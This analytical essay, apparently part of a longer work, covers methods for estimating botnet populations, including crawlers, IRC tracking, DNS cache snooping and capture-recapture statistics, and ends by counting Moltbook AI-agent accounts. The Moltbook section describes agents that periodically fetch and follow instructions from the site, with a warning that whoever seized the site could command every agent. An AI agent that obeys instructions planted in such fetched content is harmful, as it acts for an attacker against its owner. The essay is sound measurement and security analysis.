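On an average day, 44% of Hajime's IDs and 47% of Mozi's were new. Yet the botnets hardly changed in size, with Hajime losing an average of 11.5 bots a day and Mozi 1.3. Böck and colleagues thought most of the turnover in IDs was probably the same devices restarting, although new infections and clean-ups could in theory have balanced that closely for eight months. Hajime had received no update since 2018, and Mozi's operators had been under arrest since 2021, so neither botnet was gaining new ways to spread. Both also find vulnerable devices quickly, so few such devices should have remained uninfected for long. The argument is strong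 but indirect, because the crawlers could not follow a device through a restart.

A single Mozi device could have many IDs over time, and different devices often had the same ID. A bot generates its ID from the time and two numbers that the operating system assigns to running programs, and devices of the same model can have identical values for all three just after they start. Böck and colleagues therefore counted each combination of ID and AS as one bot, but this still counts two bots as one if they have the same ID and are in the same AS.

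Some changes in the measured size came from the crawlers. Mozi seemed to grow on 19 July 2022 because the researchers had added a third crawler at another location. They could find no explanation for the improved results other than the new crawler's position in the network. Hajime seemed to shrink from 24 December to 26 January because a fault had slowed two of the crawlers tracking it, and the researchers were slow to notice over the holidays. At times in October and November 2022, nearly all bots in Iran disappeared from the count together, though the devices were probably still infected. The most likely cause was that the government was restricting internet access during protests.

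### Botnets designed to resist counting

Operators can also make a count harder on purpose. According to Rossow and colleagues, bots in the Sality botnet rate their peers' reputations, and the peer-to-peer version of the banking malware Zeus automatically blocks servers that contact it too aggressively. These defences tend to make counts too low, because a blocked crawler receives no more contacts. A crawler that sends fewer requests to avoid being blocked takes longer, and more bots change address or leave before it finishes.

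Other designs make counts too high. Yan and colleagues simulated a hypothetical botnet designed to obscure its size and found that simply counting addresses could overestimate that size by a factor of ten. Correcting for address churn and NAT would not remove this error, because neither causes it.

Filtering out suspicious peers can also introduce errors. Kanich and colleagues note that an operator could make some bots behave strangely, so that researchers mistake them for other researchers and leave them out of the count. A researcher's software can also imitate a bot so well that nobody can tell them apart over the network. Kanich and colleagues had no complete solution, but they recommended that anyone who publishes a botnet's size explain how they separated bots from other users of the same protocol, and test independently whether each bot keeps one ID that no other bot uses.

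## IRC botnets: estimating size from domain-name lookups

In the mid-2000s most operators controlled their bots through Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system of text chat rooms called channels. Each bot connected to a command server running IRC, joined a channel and carried out the command in the channel's topic line. Many of these servers sent everyone in the channel a notice when a member joined or left, so a researcher using software that imitated a bot could count the members without crawling the botnet.

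### Counting from inside the channel

In *A Multifaceted Approach to Understanding the Botnet Phenomenon* (2006), Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues explain how they built such software. They ran captured malware on an isolated network with their own IRC server. When the malware connected, they could record the passwords, the channel and the pattern of its user names. They then sent it various commands and recorded its replies, so that their tracking program could give the same replies in the real channel.

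For their 2007 comparison of botnet sizes, Rajab and colleagues had data from 472 channels, collected over 300 days. In 52% of the botnets, the server exposed membership data. Rajab and colleagues counted the members of these botnets in three ways:

| What they counted | Size of the largest botnets |
|---|---|
| User IDs | over 450,000 |
| IP addresses | around 100,000 |
| Bots online at once | normally a few thousand |

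Across all the botnets, the researchers found 1,153,371 user IDs and 426,279 addresses. Neither figure is a count of machines, because one machine can belong to several botnets, and machines can change addresses or share one through NAT.

User IDs are even less reliable, partly because operators order their bots to open extra connections, called clones. Rajab and colleagues counted 2,383,500 clones in 20 of the botnets, which had about 130,000 bots in total, or about 18 clones per bot. Roughly a tenth of the clones connected to new servers, where they could make another botnet look bigger. The tracking program also left each channel about every two hours and returned under a new ID, so it would have added about 11 IDs a day unless the researchers removed them.

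The number of bots online at once is so much smaller mainly because bots came and went quickly, staying in a channel for about 25 minutes on average in the 2006 data. The IRC server's capacity also limited how many could connect at the same time.

The researchers had no member list for the other 48% of the botnets, so they looked for traces the bots left in the DNS.

### What a DNS cache reveals

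Most computers look up names in the DNS through a resolver, a server run by an internet provider, an employer or a company such as Google for many users. The resolver finds the address and keeps a copy in its cache so it can answer the next user immediately. The owner of the domain name sets how long the copy may be used, which is called the record's time to live (TTL) and is often a few minutes. When the TTL runs out, the resolver discards the copy and fetches a new one only when somebody asks for the name again.

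An outsider can ask a resolver to answer a query only from its cache. If the resolver has the record, it returns it with the number of seconds left before it expires, which proves that somebody looked up the name within the last TTL. An ordinary query would make the resolver fetch a missing record, so the researcher would detect their own lookup. *dns cache snooping attack* (2021), from the resolver software maker PowerDNS, notes that the technique cannot list everything in a cache or identify who asked. The researcher has to know the name in advance, and Rajab and colleagues knew it from the malware.

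In 2006, researchers compiled a list of 1.6 million DNS servers from the records of websites' domains and kept the roughly 800,000 that properly answered queries about cached names. Over more than 45 days, they checked these servers' caches for the names of 65 IRC servers and found at least one name on 85,000 of them, or 11%.

That share is probably too low. Rajab and colleagues counted the primary and secondary servers of one domain as a single hit, but they seem to have divided by the number of individual servers. They also report hits on 29% of the .com servers, which made up 55% of the list. This would be about 128,000 servers in .com alone, more than the total of 85,000.

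They also missed many lookups. Each server received only about 20 queries a day, to avoid burdening it. Even if all 20 had been for the same name, they would have been 72 minutes apart, and would have had a 21% chance of detecting a single lookup of a record with a TTL of 15 minutes.

But even a perfect survey of this kind counts only servers, so a server used by one bot counts as much as one used by a thousand. Rajab and colleagues therefore warned in 2007 against reading the 11% as the share of computers infected.

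### From gaps in the cache to a number of hosts

*Peeking Through the Cloud* (Rajab, Monrose and colleagues, 2008) gives a way to estimate how many computers, or hosts, are behind each resolver. After a record expires, the resolver's cache has no copy of it until the next lookup. If many hosts use the name, that gap is short.

The researchers query the resolver once per TTL, which is often enough to catch every copy. The remaining lifetime shows when the resolver stored the copy:

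time stored = time of query − (TTL − remaining lifetime)

Two such times in a row give the length of the gap:

gap = time between the two − TTL

Suppose the TTL is 300 seconds and a query at 12:02:00 returns a record with 180 seconds left. The resolver stored it at 12:00:00, and it will expire at 12:05:00. If a later query shows that the next copy dates from 12:05:30, the gap was 30 seconds. The average over many gaps gives the rate of lookups, and dividing by the rate for a single host gives the number of hosts:

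hosts = (1 ÷ mean gap) ÷ lookups per host

A mean gap of 30 seconds implies 120 lookups an hour. If each host makes two an hour, there are 60 hosts.

The resolver answers most of these 120 lookups from its cache, where the researchers cannot observe them. The method still works if lookups come at random, independent moments and at a constant average rate, because the average wait for the next lookup is then the same from any starting point, including the moment when the record expires. Rajab and colleagues write that they implicitly assume a lookup just before the expiry, but they don't need this assumption if lookups are random. They also justify adding up the hosts' rates with the wrong distribution, one that describes the wait until a given number of lookups have happened. Adding the rates is still correct, because independent random streams of lookups combine into one stream whose rate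 is the sum of theirs.

Assuming a constant rate can cause large errors. Suppose the resolver in the example has 60 active hosts for half the day and six for the other half, an average of 33. The mean gap is 30 seconds in the busy half and 300 seconds in the quiet half, but about 126 seconds over the whole day, which gives an estimate of only 14 hosts. The estimate is low because the method measures the rate of lookups only while the cache is empty, which is mostly when few hosts are active. Separate estimates for each part of the day would avoid this. The error is also small at resolvers with only a few bots, where the gaps are always much longer than the TTL.

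### How accurate the estimates were

Rajab and colleagues first tested the method on a university department's resolver, whose logs showed how many computers had looked up Google and CNN. They took the hourly number of lookups per host, 2.63 for Google and 0.78 for CNN, from a day of campus-wide traffic. They then tried the method on two botnets whose members they could count from IRC logs.

| Name looked up | Number in the logs | Estimate | Estimate ÷ logs |
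|---|---|---|---|
| www.google.com | 104 | 93 | 0.89 |
| www.cnn.com | 26 | 30 | 1.15 |
| Botnet I's server | 12,700 | 8,400 | 0.66 |
| Botnet II's server | 10,690 | 6,350 | 0.59 |

Both website estimates are within the 20% margin the researchers had set. That margin is about right for 100 gaps, since the chance error at 95% confidence is 1.96 ÷ √100, or 19.6%. For Google, the printed rate of 240 lookups an hour gives 91 hosts instead of 93, probably because of rounding.

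The new estimates for the two botnets were 34% and 41% below the logged numbers. Counting the resolvers with a hit had given much less accurate figures of 1,700 and 1,452. Rajab and colleagues claim "more than a three fold improvement in accuracy", but the error shrank by a factor of only 2.6 for the first botnet and 2.1 for the second.

They attribute the shortfall mainly to resolvers missing from their list. About half of the servers they had collected did not answer outside queries correctly, and resolvers that serve only a provider's own customers may never have been on the list. The lookup rate may also have contributed. From the logs of 470 botnets, they calculated that a bot joined its channel every 6.4 hours on average, but they excluded intervals longer than 24 hours to limit the effect of address churn. If some bots really did stay away for days, the true rate was lower and the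 number of bots higher.

The logged numbers are also uncertain because they count each IP address as one bot. If address churn inflated them, the estimates are closer to the truth than they seem. The two methods may also have covered different periods. A resolver with a single bot behind it would take about four weeks to produce 100 gaps, and many bots could join or leave in that time.

### Trufflehunter: rare software on public resolvers

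The gap model assumes that a resolver has one cache. Large public resolvers have many, and each query reaches only one. *Trufflehunter* (Randall, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this to count users of rare software in the United States by estimating how many separate caches contain a name.

It tells caches apart by the time left before their copies of the record expire. If one reply shows 550 seconds left and another, ten seconds later, shows 540, both probably came from the same cache. If the second reply shows 575 instead, it must have come from a different one. Phones and computers also keep their own copies of DNS records, so a device normally sends only one query per TTL and fills at most one cache. Ten filled caches therefore indicate at least ten users.

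Randall and colleagues tested Trufflehunter by having 916 volunteer-run RIPE Atlas probes look up a domain name the researchers controlled. The tool missed about 10% of the filled caches at OpenDNS and about 50% at Quad9, where some servers don't respond to queries that ask only for cached answers. Its error at most Cloudflare locations ranged from −5% to +15%, so its estimate can be too high and is not always a lower bound.

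Randall and colleagues applied this method to stalkerware, apps that secretly report what someone does on their phone. They installed the apps on their own phone and recorded its traffic for 18 days to learn how often each app makes a lookup on its own, which gave them the rate per host that is usually missing. Between March and May 2020 they found at least 5,758 people in the United States whose phones had apps designed to stay hidden. They could not tell how many of these apps were used by abusive partners and how many by others, such as parents.

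For websites that sell essays to students, the paper reports only lookups per day. People visit such sites at irregular times, and nobody knows how many visits one person makes.

*MudHunter* (Succar, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) reports that the technique still works on the main public resolvers. The study checked 1,247 domain names of botnet command servers from 130 locations, every six hours for a week in April 2025. It mapped where the names were active but did not estimate how many bots each botnet had.

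### What limits the method

The rate in the gap model's formula should be how often a program connects to its server, even though caching on the user's device makes lookups less frequent. If the TTL is five minutes, a program that connects every minute makes at most 12 lookups an hour, because the device reuses its copy in between, but the right rate is still 60. The resolver passes on the record's remaining lifetime, so the device's copy expires at the same moment as the resolver's. Every device then has to look up the name again the next time it connects, so the gap depends on how often the devices connect. An analyst who used 12 would overestimate the number of hosts by a factor of five. If devices keep records for longer than they should, the gaps grow and the estimate becomes too low.

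A home router or office server may also keep its own cache and pass on only the lookups it can't answer. All the machines behind it then look like one host, much as they do behind NAT.

At the other extreme, a resolver can have too many users. Resolvers return lifetimes in whole seconds, so gaps that average less than a second are too short to measure well. A mean gap of one second corresponds to 3,600 lookups an hour, or 1,800 hosts that make two each. Trufflehunter has a similar limit because it cannot detect a second user of a cache that is already filled. Cloudflare's caches at each location are linked and behave as one, so with 46 locations in the United States, Trufflehunter could count at most 46 Cloudflare users there per TTL.

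Encrypted DNS may affect estimates based on cached lookups more indirectly than directly. It hides a lookup from anyone who monitors the connection, but the resolver still reads the lookup and stores the answer in the same cache, as Randall and colleagues note. However, when Firefox introduced encrypted lookups, it made Cloudflare the default resolver for its American users, which moved them to the resolver where Trufflehunter can count the fewest people.

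Cache queries can also miss bots because Quad9 and OpenDNS use blocklists, which can hide bots from these queries as they do from sinkholes. Many other resolvers ignore queries from outside their network, although APNIC's *Cache me outside* describes how to reach them through open forwarders, devices inside the network that pass on anyone's queries. Randall and colleagues avoided small open resolvers because many are misconfigured home devices, where a cache hit could reveal what a single household does online.

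Outsiders can also inflate an estimate. The servers that Rajab and colleagues kept all accepted ordinary lookups from strangers. If someone sent such a server a lookup one second after each time the cached record expired, the server would appear to handle 3,600 lookups an hour. Assuming each bot makes one lookup every 6.4 hours, that would suggest about 23,000 bots behind a single resolver.

Even without manipulation, an error in the assumed lookup rate carries over fully into the estimate, since halving the assumed rate doubles the estimated number of hosts. Researchers can measure the rate for malware or stalkerware by running a copy, because every copy follows much the same schedule. An AI agent's rate may depend on the task its owner gave it, so researchers would learn little about other owners' agents from a laboratory test.

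## Capture-recapture: estimating members that no sample contains

A sinkhole, a crawl or a survey of DNS caches misses part of a botnet, and its log does not show how large that part is. Capture-recapture can estimate it from two incomplete counts of the same population, because the number of members that appear in both depends on how much of the population each count covers. Ecologists have long used this method to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

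### Two samples

Suppose one researcher records 2,000 members of a botnet, another records 1,500, and 300 bots are on both lists. The first researcher had therefore recorded 300 of the second researcher's 1,500 bots, or 20%. If the second list is a fair cross-section of the botnet, the first researcher must also have recorded about 20% of the whole botnet, which then has 10,000 members. With samples of n1 and n2 members that share m, the general formula is:

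N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The two researchers recorded 3,200 different bots between them, so an estimated 6,800 are on neither list.

The overlap varies by chance. In a botnet of 10,000, samples of this size share 300 bots on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3, or 4.8%. The estimate has about the same relative error, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9,100 to 10,900. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) quotes an approximation by the statistician Douglas Chapman that would make the range about a fifth wider. The approximation leaves out a factor of (1 − n1/N) × (1 − n2/N), which is close to 1 only when both samples are small parts of the population.

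The simple formula is also slightly too high on average. An overlap of 250 instead of 300 raises the estimate by 2,000, while an overlap of 350 lowers it by only 1,429. Chapman's correction removes most of this bias:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

In the example, Chapman's version gives 9,977 instead of 10,000. The correction matters more when samples are small. Samples of 200 and 150 from the same botnet would share three bots on average and none about 5% of the time, in which case the simple formula divides by zero. Chapman's version always gives a number, but with samples this small it is about 5% too low on average. According to Cheng and colleagues, its bias stays within one member if the two samples together are smaller than half the population and the expected overlap exceeds the natural logarithm of N, which is 9.2 here. Chapman also proved that no formula is unbiased for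 every population and sample size.

### When the assumptions fail

The researchers have to recognise each bot that they both recorded. If they identify bots by IP address, and half of the 300 shared bots changed address between the samples, they find only 150 matches and estimate 20,000 bots. NAT can cause an underestimate, because two different bots behind one router look like the same bot. Two websites that know the same AI agent under different account names would find no match.

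The estimate is also wrong if both samples favour the same members. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 bots are on computers that are almost always switched on. Each of these has a 60% chance of being in the first sample and a 45% chance of being in the second, while the other 8,000 have chances of 10% and 7.5%. The samples still contain 2,000 and 1,500 bots, but they now share 600, so the estimate falls to 5,000. If the researchers can tell the two groups apart, they can estimate each one separately. The samples contain 1,200 and 900 bots from the first group and share 540 of them, which gives an estimate of 2,000. They contain 800 and 600 from the second group and share 60, which gives 8,000 and brings the total back to 10,000.

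Differences between bots do not bias the estimate if they affect only one of the samples. A sample that is much more likely to include some bots than others can therefore be combined with one that gives every bot the same chance.

IP addresses make this condition harder to meet. *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* (Weaver, 2010) compares an address shared by 100 infected machines with one that passes in turn among 100 machines, only one of which is infected. An observer records the shared address if any of the 100 machines is active, but records the other only while the infected machine holds it. The shared address is therefore much more likely to appear in both samples.

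Appearing in one sample can also make a member less likely to appear in the other, which makes the estimate too high. A Torpig bot stopped looking for a command server once one gave a valid reply. Two research groups that ran sinkholes at different Torpig domain names on the same day would therefore have recorded hardly any of the same bots. With samples of 2,000 and 1,500 bots and no overlap, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 3,003,500, even if those 3,500 bots are the whole botnet.

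Some bots may be out of reach of both researchers, for instance because a firewall blocks their traffic. An extra 5,000 such bots would change neither list, so the estimate would still be 10,000 for a botnet of 15,000.

Finally, the population should not change between the samples. If half of the bots leave and the same number of new ones join, only 150 of the expected 300 matches remain. The estimate is then 20,000, although 10,000 bots are present at any moment and 15,000 belonged to the botnet at some point. If bots only leave, and each is equally likely to leave, the formula correctly gives the size at the time of the first sample. If bots only join, it gives the size at the time of the second.

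| Situation | Shared bots found | Estimate | True live population |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Address churn hides half the matches | 150 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Half the members are replaced | 150 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Both samples favour the same members | 600 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 more members are out of reach | 300 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

The researchers know only the second and third columns. They cannot tell from an overlap of 150 whether bots changed address or left, or whether the botnet really has 20,000 members.

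### Repeated sampling

More samples give a more precise estimate and some warning of trouble. Schnabel's method marks every new member in each sample and compares all later samples with the growing number of marked members. If M is the number already marked before a sample of n members, and m of those n have marks, then:

N = sum of (n × M) ÷ sum of m

After the first two samples in the original example, 3,200 bots are marked. A third sample of 1,000 should contain 320 of them, and the combined estimate is (1,500 × 2,000 + 1,000 × 3,200) ÷ (300 + 320) = 10,000.

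When the samples favour busy bots, a third sample with the same bias would contain about 535 of the 2,900 marked bots. This sample alone gives an estimate of 5,421, compared with 5,000 from the first two. The estimates rise because the busy bots are already marked and later samples gradually reach the others. A steady rise suggests that some members are harder to observe, although a growing botnet would produce one too. Schnabel's combined estimate is still only 5,198, about half the true number.

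Cheng and colleagues give another version for any number of samples, based on the share of the population that no sample contains. If r is the number of different members recorded, then for three samples:

1 − r/N = (1 − n1/N) × (1 − n2/N) × (1 − n3/N)

The estimate provably approaches the true number if researchers take enough samples to leave almost no members unrecorded. With samples of 1,000 from a population of 10,000, it would take about 88 samples before the expected number of unrecorded members fell below one. A botnet's membership would change before researchers could take that many.

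### A lower bound from rare sightings

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to allow for differences between members without knowing what causes them. Her method uses only the number of members recorded exactly once, f1, and exactly twice, f2. If S is the number recorded at all, then:

N is at least S + f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

If a member is seen at random moments, λ times on average, the chances of seeing it zero, one and two times are e^−λ, λ × e^−λ and λ² × e^−λ ÷ 2. When λ is the same for every member, the number never seen is therefore f1² ÷ (2 × f2), where f1 and f2 are the numbers of members seen exactly once and exactly twice. When λ varies between members, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the number never seen is at least that large.

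Suppose researchers record the 2,000 busy bots an average of three times each and the other 8,000 an average of 0.5 times each. They would see about 5,048 bots, 2,725 of them once and 1,055 twice. Chao's lower bound would then be about 8,570. Cheng and colleagues describe a simpler method that assumes the same λ for every bot, which would give about 6,380 here. Chao's figure is much closer to the true total of 10,000. It would also remain a valid lower bound if some bots were out of reach of all observers, because those bots would only make the true total larger.

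Address churn invalidates the lower bound. If a bot appears three times under three different addresses, a researcher who counts addresses records three members seen once each, which raises f1 and can push the bound above the true number. The sightings must also be roughly independent. Torpig bots called three times an hour whenever they were online, so a bot seen once was almost certain to be seen again within minutes. For bots like these, a researcher could pick a few widely spaced hours and count how many of them each bot appeared in.

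### Three or more lists

With two lists, researchers have three counts: the bots on both lists, those only on the first and those only on the second. They need all three to estimate the population and the coverage of each list, so they can't also check whether the lists tend to include the same bots. Three lists give seven counts, which are enough to estimate how far each pair of lists overlaps beyond chance, usually with a log-linear model.

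Some assumption is still necessary to reach the bots on no list. The usual one is that the association between two lists, measured by an odds ratio, is the same among bots on the third list as among the rest. This gives:

bots on no list = (on all three × only on 1 × only on 2 × only on 3) ÷ (only on 1 and 2 × only on 1 and 3 × only on 2 and 3)

For the three samples that favour busy bots, the estimated number of unrecorded bots is 165 × 1,165 × 765 × 465 ÷ (435 × 235 × 135), or about 4,955. Adding the 3,365 recorded bots gives 8,320. Schnabel's method gave 5,198 from the same samples, so modelling the dependence removes about two thirds of the error. The remaining error comes from the assumption about the third list. The data cannot test that assumption, because the test would require knowing how many bots are on no list.

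Zander, Andrew and Armitage applied log-linear models to the whole internet in *Capturing Ghosts* (2014). They combined addresses that answered pings (test messages) with addresses from network traffic and server logs, and estimated that 1.2 billion IPv4 addresses were in use, about 45% of those publicly routed. It makes sense to allow for dependence between these sources, because many home computers visit websites but ignore pings, while other devices do the reverse. The study avoided the biggest matching problem in botnet counts because it counted addresses rather than the machines behind them. Nobody has a complete list of addresses in use, so there was no true total to check the estimate against.

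### Populations that change

If members come and go, researchers need at least three samples at different times. The third sample shows how many of the bots marked in the first were still present at the second, including those the second sample missed. The Jolly-Seber model is the best-known method of this kind.

Take the botnet of 10,000 that replaces half its members between samples, and add a third sample of 2,000 after another such replacement. Of the 1,500 bots in the second sample, 750 remain, and the third sample contains 20% of them, or 150. It also contains 85 bots that were in the first sample but not in the second. If members of both groups are equally likely to reappear, those 85 represent 85 × 1,500 ÷ 150 = 850 marked bots that were present at the second sample but escaped it. Together with the 150 that it did contain, 1,000 marked bots were present. The population at that time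 was therefore:

N = 1,500 × 1,000 ÷ 150 = 10,000

The two-sample formula had given 20,000. The model also shows that only half of the 2,000 bots from the first sample survived until the second.

This calculation would give the same result if no bot had left and half of them had changed address each time. A changed address looks like one departure and one arrival, but the number of addresses in use stays the same. Jolly-Seber can therefore estimate the live population correctly from address data if bots do not share addresses and all change address at similar rates. It would still count thousands of new infections that never happened, so it cannot estimate the footprint.

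### Overlapping samples of peer-to-peer networks

Computers in a peer-to-peer network often need to know how large the network is, although each knows only a few others. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (Jesus, Baquero and Almeida, 2011) lists capture-recapture among the methods that use random walks to estimate this size. In a random walk, one peer passes a message to a randomly chosen neighbour, which does the same. After enough steps, the message's position depends very little on where it started. Researchers can use the peers that one set of messages reaches as the first sample and those that another set reaches as the second.

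If links work in both directions, however, a simple random walk reaches a peer with 40 neighbours ten times as often as a peer with four. Both samples then favour well-connected peers. For small samples, the result is approximately:

estimate = N × (average number of neighbours)² ÷ average of (number of neighbours)²

Suppose half of 10,000 peers have five neighbours and the other half have 45. The average number of neighbours is 25, the average of the squared counts is 1,025, and the estimate is about 6,100. A researcher can correct this by giving well-connected peers less weight or by rejecting some of the walk's moves to them. Neither correction accounts for bots behind NAT that the walk can never reach.

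The crawls and sensors described earlier for Storm and Hajime also produced overlapping samples. Kang and colleagues' sensors in Storm recorded 87% of the addresses that their crawler found over eight days. If the two samples were independent, the sensors recorded 87% of all addresses, and the full number was about 15% higher than the sensors' count. But the crawler could not reach about 40% of the bots, so its list is weak evidence of how well the sensors covered those. Both methods were also more likely to miss bots that were online only briefly, so the full number was probably more than 15% above the sensors' count.

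For Hajime, the crawl contained all but 110,630 of the almost 3 million addresses the sensors recorded. The two methods together recorded 5.4 million addresses, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate adds only about 90,000 that both missed. Incomplete coverage was apparently a much smaller problem for this count than address churn.

### Visitors to Tor onion sites

Simulations can test capture-recapture properly because the true number is known. Jaggard and Syverson (2017), in *When The Man really is out to get you*, simulated an eavesdropper who wants to know how many people often visit a particular onion site, a website reachable only through the Tor anonymity network. Tor sends each connection through a chain of relays run by volunteers. A user keeps the same first relay, called a guard, for a long time, while the second, or middle, relay changes. An eavesdropper who runs some of the middle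 relays sees the guard but not the user, so must count guards instead of people. Jaggard and Syverson assume that the eavesdropper can recognise the site from its traffic pattern.

The simulated network had 2,500 guards and 5,000 middle relays, and the eavesdropper controlled a quarter of the middle relays. In the standard setting, 25 targeted users visited the site ten times in each of two periods, and 225 others visited twice. The eavesdropper marked every guard that appeared at least three times in the first period, did the same in the second, and applied Chapman's formula to the two lists. Jaggard and Syverson ran each setting 10,000 times.

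The estimates were reasonable when there were few other visitors, but far off when the 25 targeted users were only 1% of all visitors. They improved as the eavesdropper controlled more relays, though most of the gain came by the time its share reached a fifth to a third. Giving each user several guards generally made the estimates worse.

A person who visits twice can't reach the threshold of three alone, but several such people may use the same guard. With 2,475 occasional visitors, about 64 guards would pass the threshold this way in each period, compared with about 15 guards of targeted users. With the expected numbers, Chapman's formula gives roughly 300 targeted users instead of 25. With only 225 occasional visitors, it gives about 26. The settings suggest that the formula fails in the larger crowd because most of the marked guards do not belong to the group it is supposed to count,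 and because busy guards tend to pass the threshold in both periods.

The simulation favoured the method in other ways too. Every user in a group visited equally often in both periods, and nobody joined or left. Real visitors would differ more, so success in the standard setting does not show that the method would work on Tor.

### Weaver's model of Conficker C

One sample is enough if researchers know each member's chance of being in it. If a sensor has a 20% chance of recording each bot and logs 2,000 bots, the estimated total is 2,000 ÷ 0.2, or 10,000. If the probabilities differ, each recorded bot counts as 1 divided by its own probability, so a bot with a 10% chance counts as ten. Researchers rarely know these probabilities, but Weaver could calculate them for Conficker C, a variant of the Conficker worm, from its behaviour.

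A machine infected with Conficker C looked for peers by contacting random IP addresses. Researchers had worked out how the worm chose port numbers for these connections, so they could recognise the connections in summaries of network traffic. Weaver used data from a private network with about 0.15% of all IP addresses. From 5 March to 24 April 2009, this network received such scans from 33.6 million addresses, which means an average of at least 659,000 different addresses a day. Kaspersky found only 200,652 addresses in the worm's peer-to-peer network over 24 hours in April, according to The Register's *Conficker botnet wake up call only pinged zombie minority* (2009).

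In a laboratory test, an infected machine settled at about 200 connection attempts every five minutes, or 2,400 an hour. On average, 0.15% of these, or 3.6 an hour, would reach the monitored network. The number of hits varies randomly around this average, and the chance of none at all in an hour is e^−3.6, or 2.7%. The basic estimate for any group of machines is:

machines = hits per hour ÷ 3.6

A company whose computers produce 360 hits an hour would have about 100 infected machines, whether they share one address or use many. Weaver thus avoided the errors from NAT and address churn by counting machines from the worm's behaviour rather than from their IP addresses.

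The scanning rate was not constant, however. The laboratory machine began at 1,000 to 2,000 attempts every five minutes and slowed down over two hours. Restarts and new network connections could also cause bursts, during which one machine would look like several. Weaver's model therefore puts each machine in one of three states every hour: off, in a burst, or returning to its normal rate. If q is the normal number of hits, a burst multiplies it by ω, and the excess shrinks by a factor α each hour, then k hours after the burst:

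expected hits = q × (1 + α^k × (ω − 1))

With q = 3.6, a ninefold burst and α = 0.5, the machine would average 32.4 hits in the first hour, then 18, 10.8 and 7.2 in the next three. The chances of switching off or starting a burst can depend on the time of day. Weaver proposed connecting machines with addresses through a table that lists the share of each machine's traffic appearing under each address. The table has versions for NAT, for daily address reassignment and for networks that spread traffic over several shared addresses.

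The normal scanning rate is the weak point of the estimate. When many machines scan steadily and independently, their combined hits follow the same distribution as those of half as many machines scanning twice as fast. Only bursts and pauses can help separate these cases, and Weaver acknowledges that the data contain little information for separating them when both the number of machines and their rates are uncertain. The estimate then depends heavily on the laboratory rate, just as the DNS cache estimates depended on the assumed number of lookups per host. Weaver later notes in *Visualizing and Modeling the Scanning Behavior of the Conficker Botnet* (2015) that controlled environments do not reproduce the variety of real users' behaviour.

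Other traffic could also be mistaken for Conficker C's scans. Before 17 March, CAIDA, a research centre that monitors traffic to unused addresses, recorded up to 400,000 apparent Conficker C hosts per hour, which it attributed to false recognition. Weaver's data begin on 5 March, so the first 12 days may include similar errors.

Weaver's 2010 proposal contains no estimate of the total. Weaver suggests checking the model by comparing its scanning rates with those from the laboratory. This test could reveal a poor fit but could not confirm the number of machines. No reliable total was available for comparison, since published estimates of Conficker's size differed by millions.

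## Moltbook: accounts, active agents and owners

Botnet researchers knew they wanted to count infected machines, but researchers studying AI agents also have to decide what to count. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its membership could be counted as 1.5 million registered accounts, 185,000 accounts that wrote something or 17,000 account owners.

### How agents join

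The typical Moltbook member runs on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps and lets it work as a personal assistant. OpenClaw agents learn new tasks from skills, which are files of written instructions. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes the skill for joining the site. The owner sends the agent a link to this skill, and the agent registers an account. The agent then receives an API key, a secret string it must send with every later request, and a link for its owner, who claims the agent by posting a message on X.

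The skill then adds Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a list of tasks that OpenClaw goes through at regular intervals. If at least four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent fetches a file from Moltbook and follows the instructions in it. One copy of the skill on ClawHub, a site for sharing skills, gives the same interval, but another gives 30 minutes.

A bot interacts with its command server in much the same way, so Moltbook's operator can count agents as the Santa Barbara group counted Torpig machines, using the API key instead of the machine identifier. An agent on the four-hour schedule visits up to six times a day, so a one-day window would include nearly all running agents. Willison warns that anyone who took over the site could send instructions to all the agents at once. But an agent also has instructions from its owner, and its model may refuse to follow the site's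 instructions.

Moltbook's operator cannot see OpenClaw agents that never joined. Outsiders also miss agents that only read and vote, because those agents leave no posts or comments under their names.

### 1.5 million accounts and 17,000 owners

The count of owners comes from a security failure. At the end of January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a key in the website's code that let anyone read and change Moltbook's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, while the database's table of owners had just over 17,000 entries, an average of 88 accounts per owner.

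Nothing limited how many accounts one person could create, so a short script could have registered millions. The speed of growth suggests that scripts created most of the accounts. Willison's screenshot of the front page on 30 January shows 32,912 agents, and the total grew about 45-fold over roughly the next two days.

Probably very few owners had close to the average of 88 accounts. If a few scripts had registered 1.4 million of the accounts, the remaining owners would have had about six each. Dividing accounts by owners also assumes that every account had an owner. An account exists as soon as an agent registers, before anyone has claimed it, and Wiz does not report how many accounts were still unclaimed. One person can also have several X accounts, so the table of owners may list the same person more than once.

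Moltbook did not check whether an account belonged to an AI system. Anyone could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that the site could not distinguish an AI from "a human with a script". The count of registered accounts may therefore include accounts that no AI system ran, just as the count of Eleven11bot included healthy cameras. Strangers could also write directly to the database until Wiz reported the fault, so they could have added accounts without registering them.

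### Accounts that wrote something

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted Moltbook accounts with a crawler that repeatedly asked the site for its newest posts, downloaded the comments under each one and recorded which accounts had written them. Between 27 January and 6 October 2026, it found 184,909 accounts that had posted or commented. The crawler therefore found nothing written in those eight months by at least 1.3 million of the accounts registered by the beginning of February.

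The number of accounts writing each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch. Two thirds of all the accounts that ever wrote anything did so that week. By October, fewer than about 12,400 accounts were writing each week, less than 1% of those registered. A footprint cannot show this decline because it is a cumulative count.

De Marzo and colleagues put the active share of registered accounts at about 12%. They divided the number of accounts that wrote something over eight months by a registration total that the site had already reached in its first week, so any later registrations would make the share smaller. Some accounts that wrote nothing may still have been checking in and voting.

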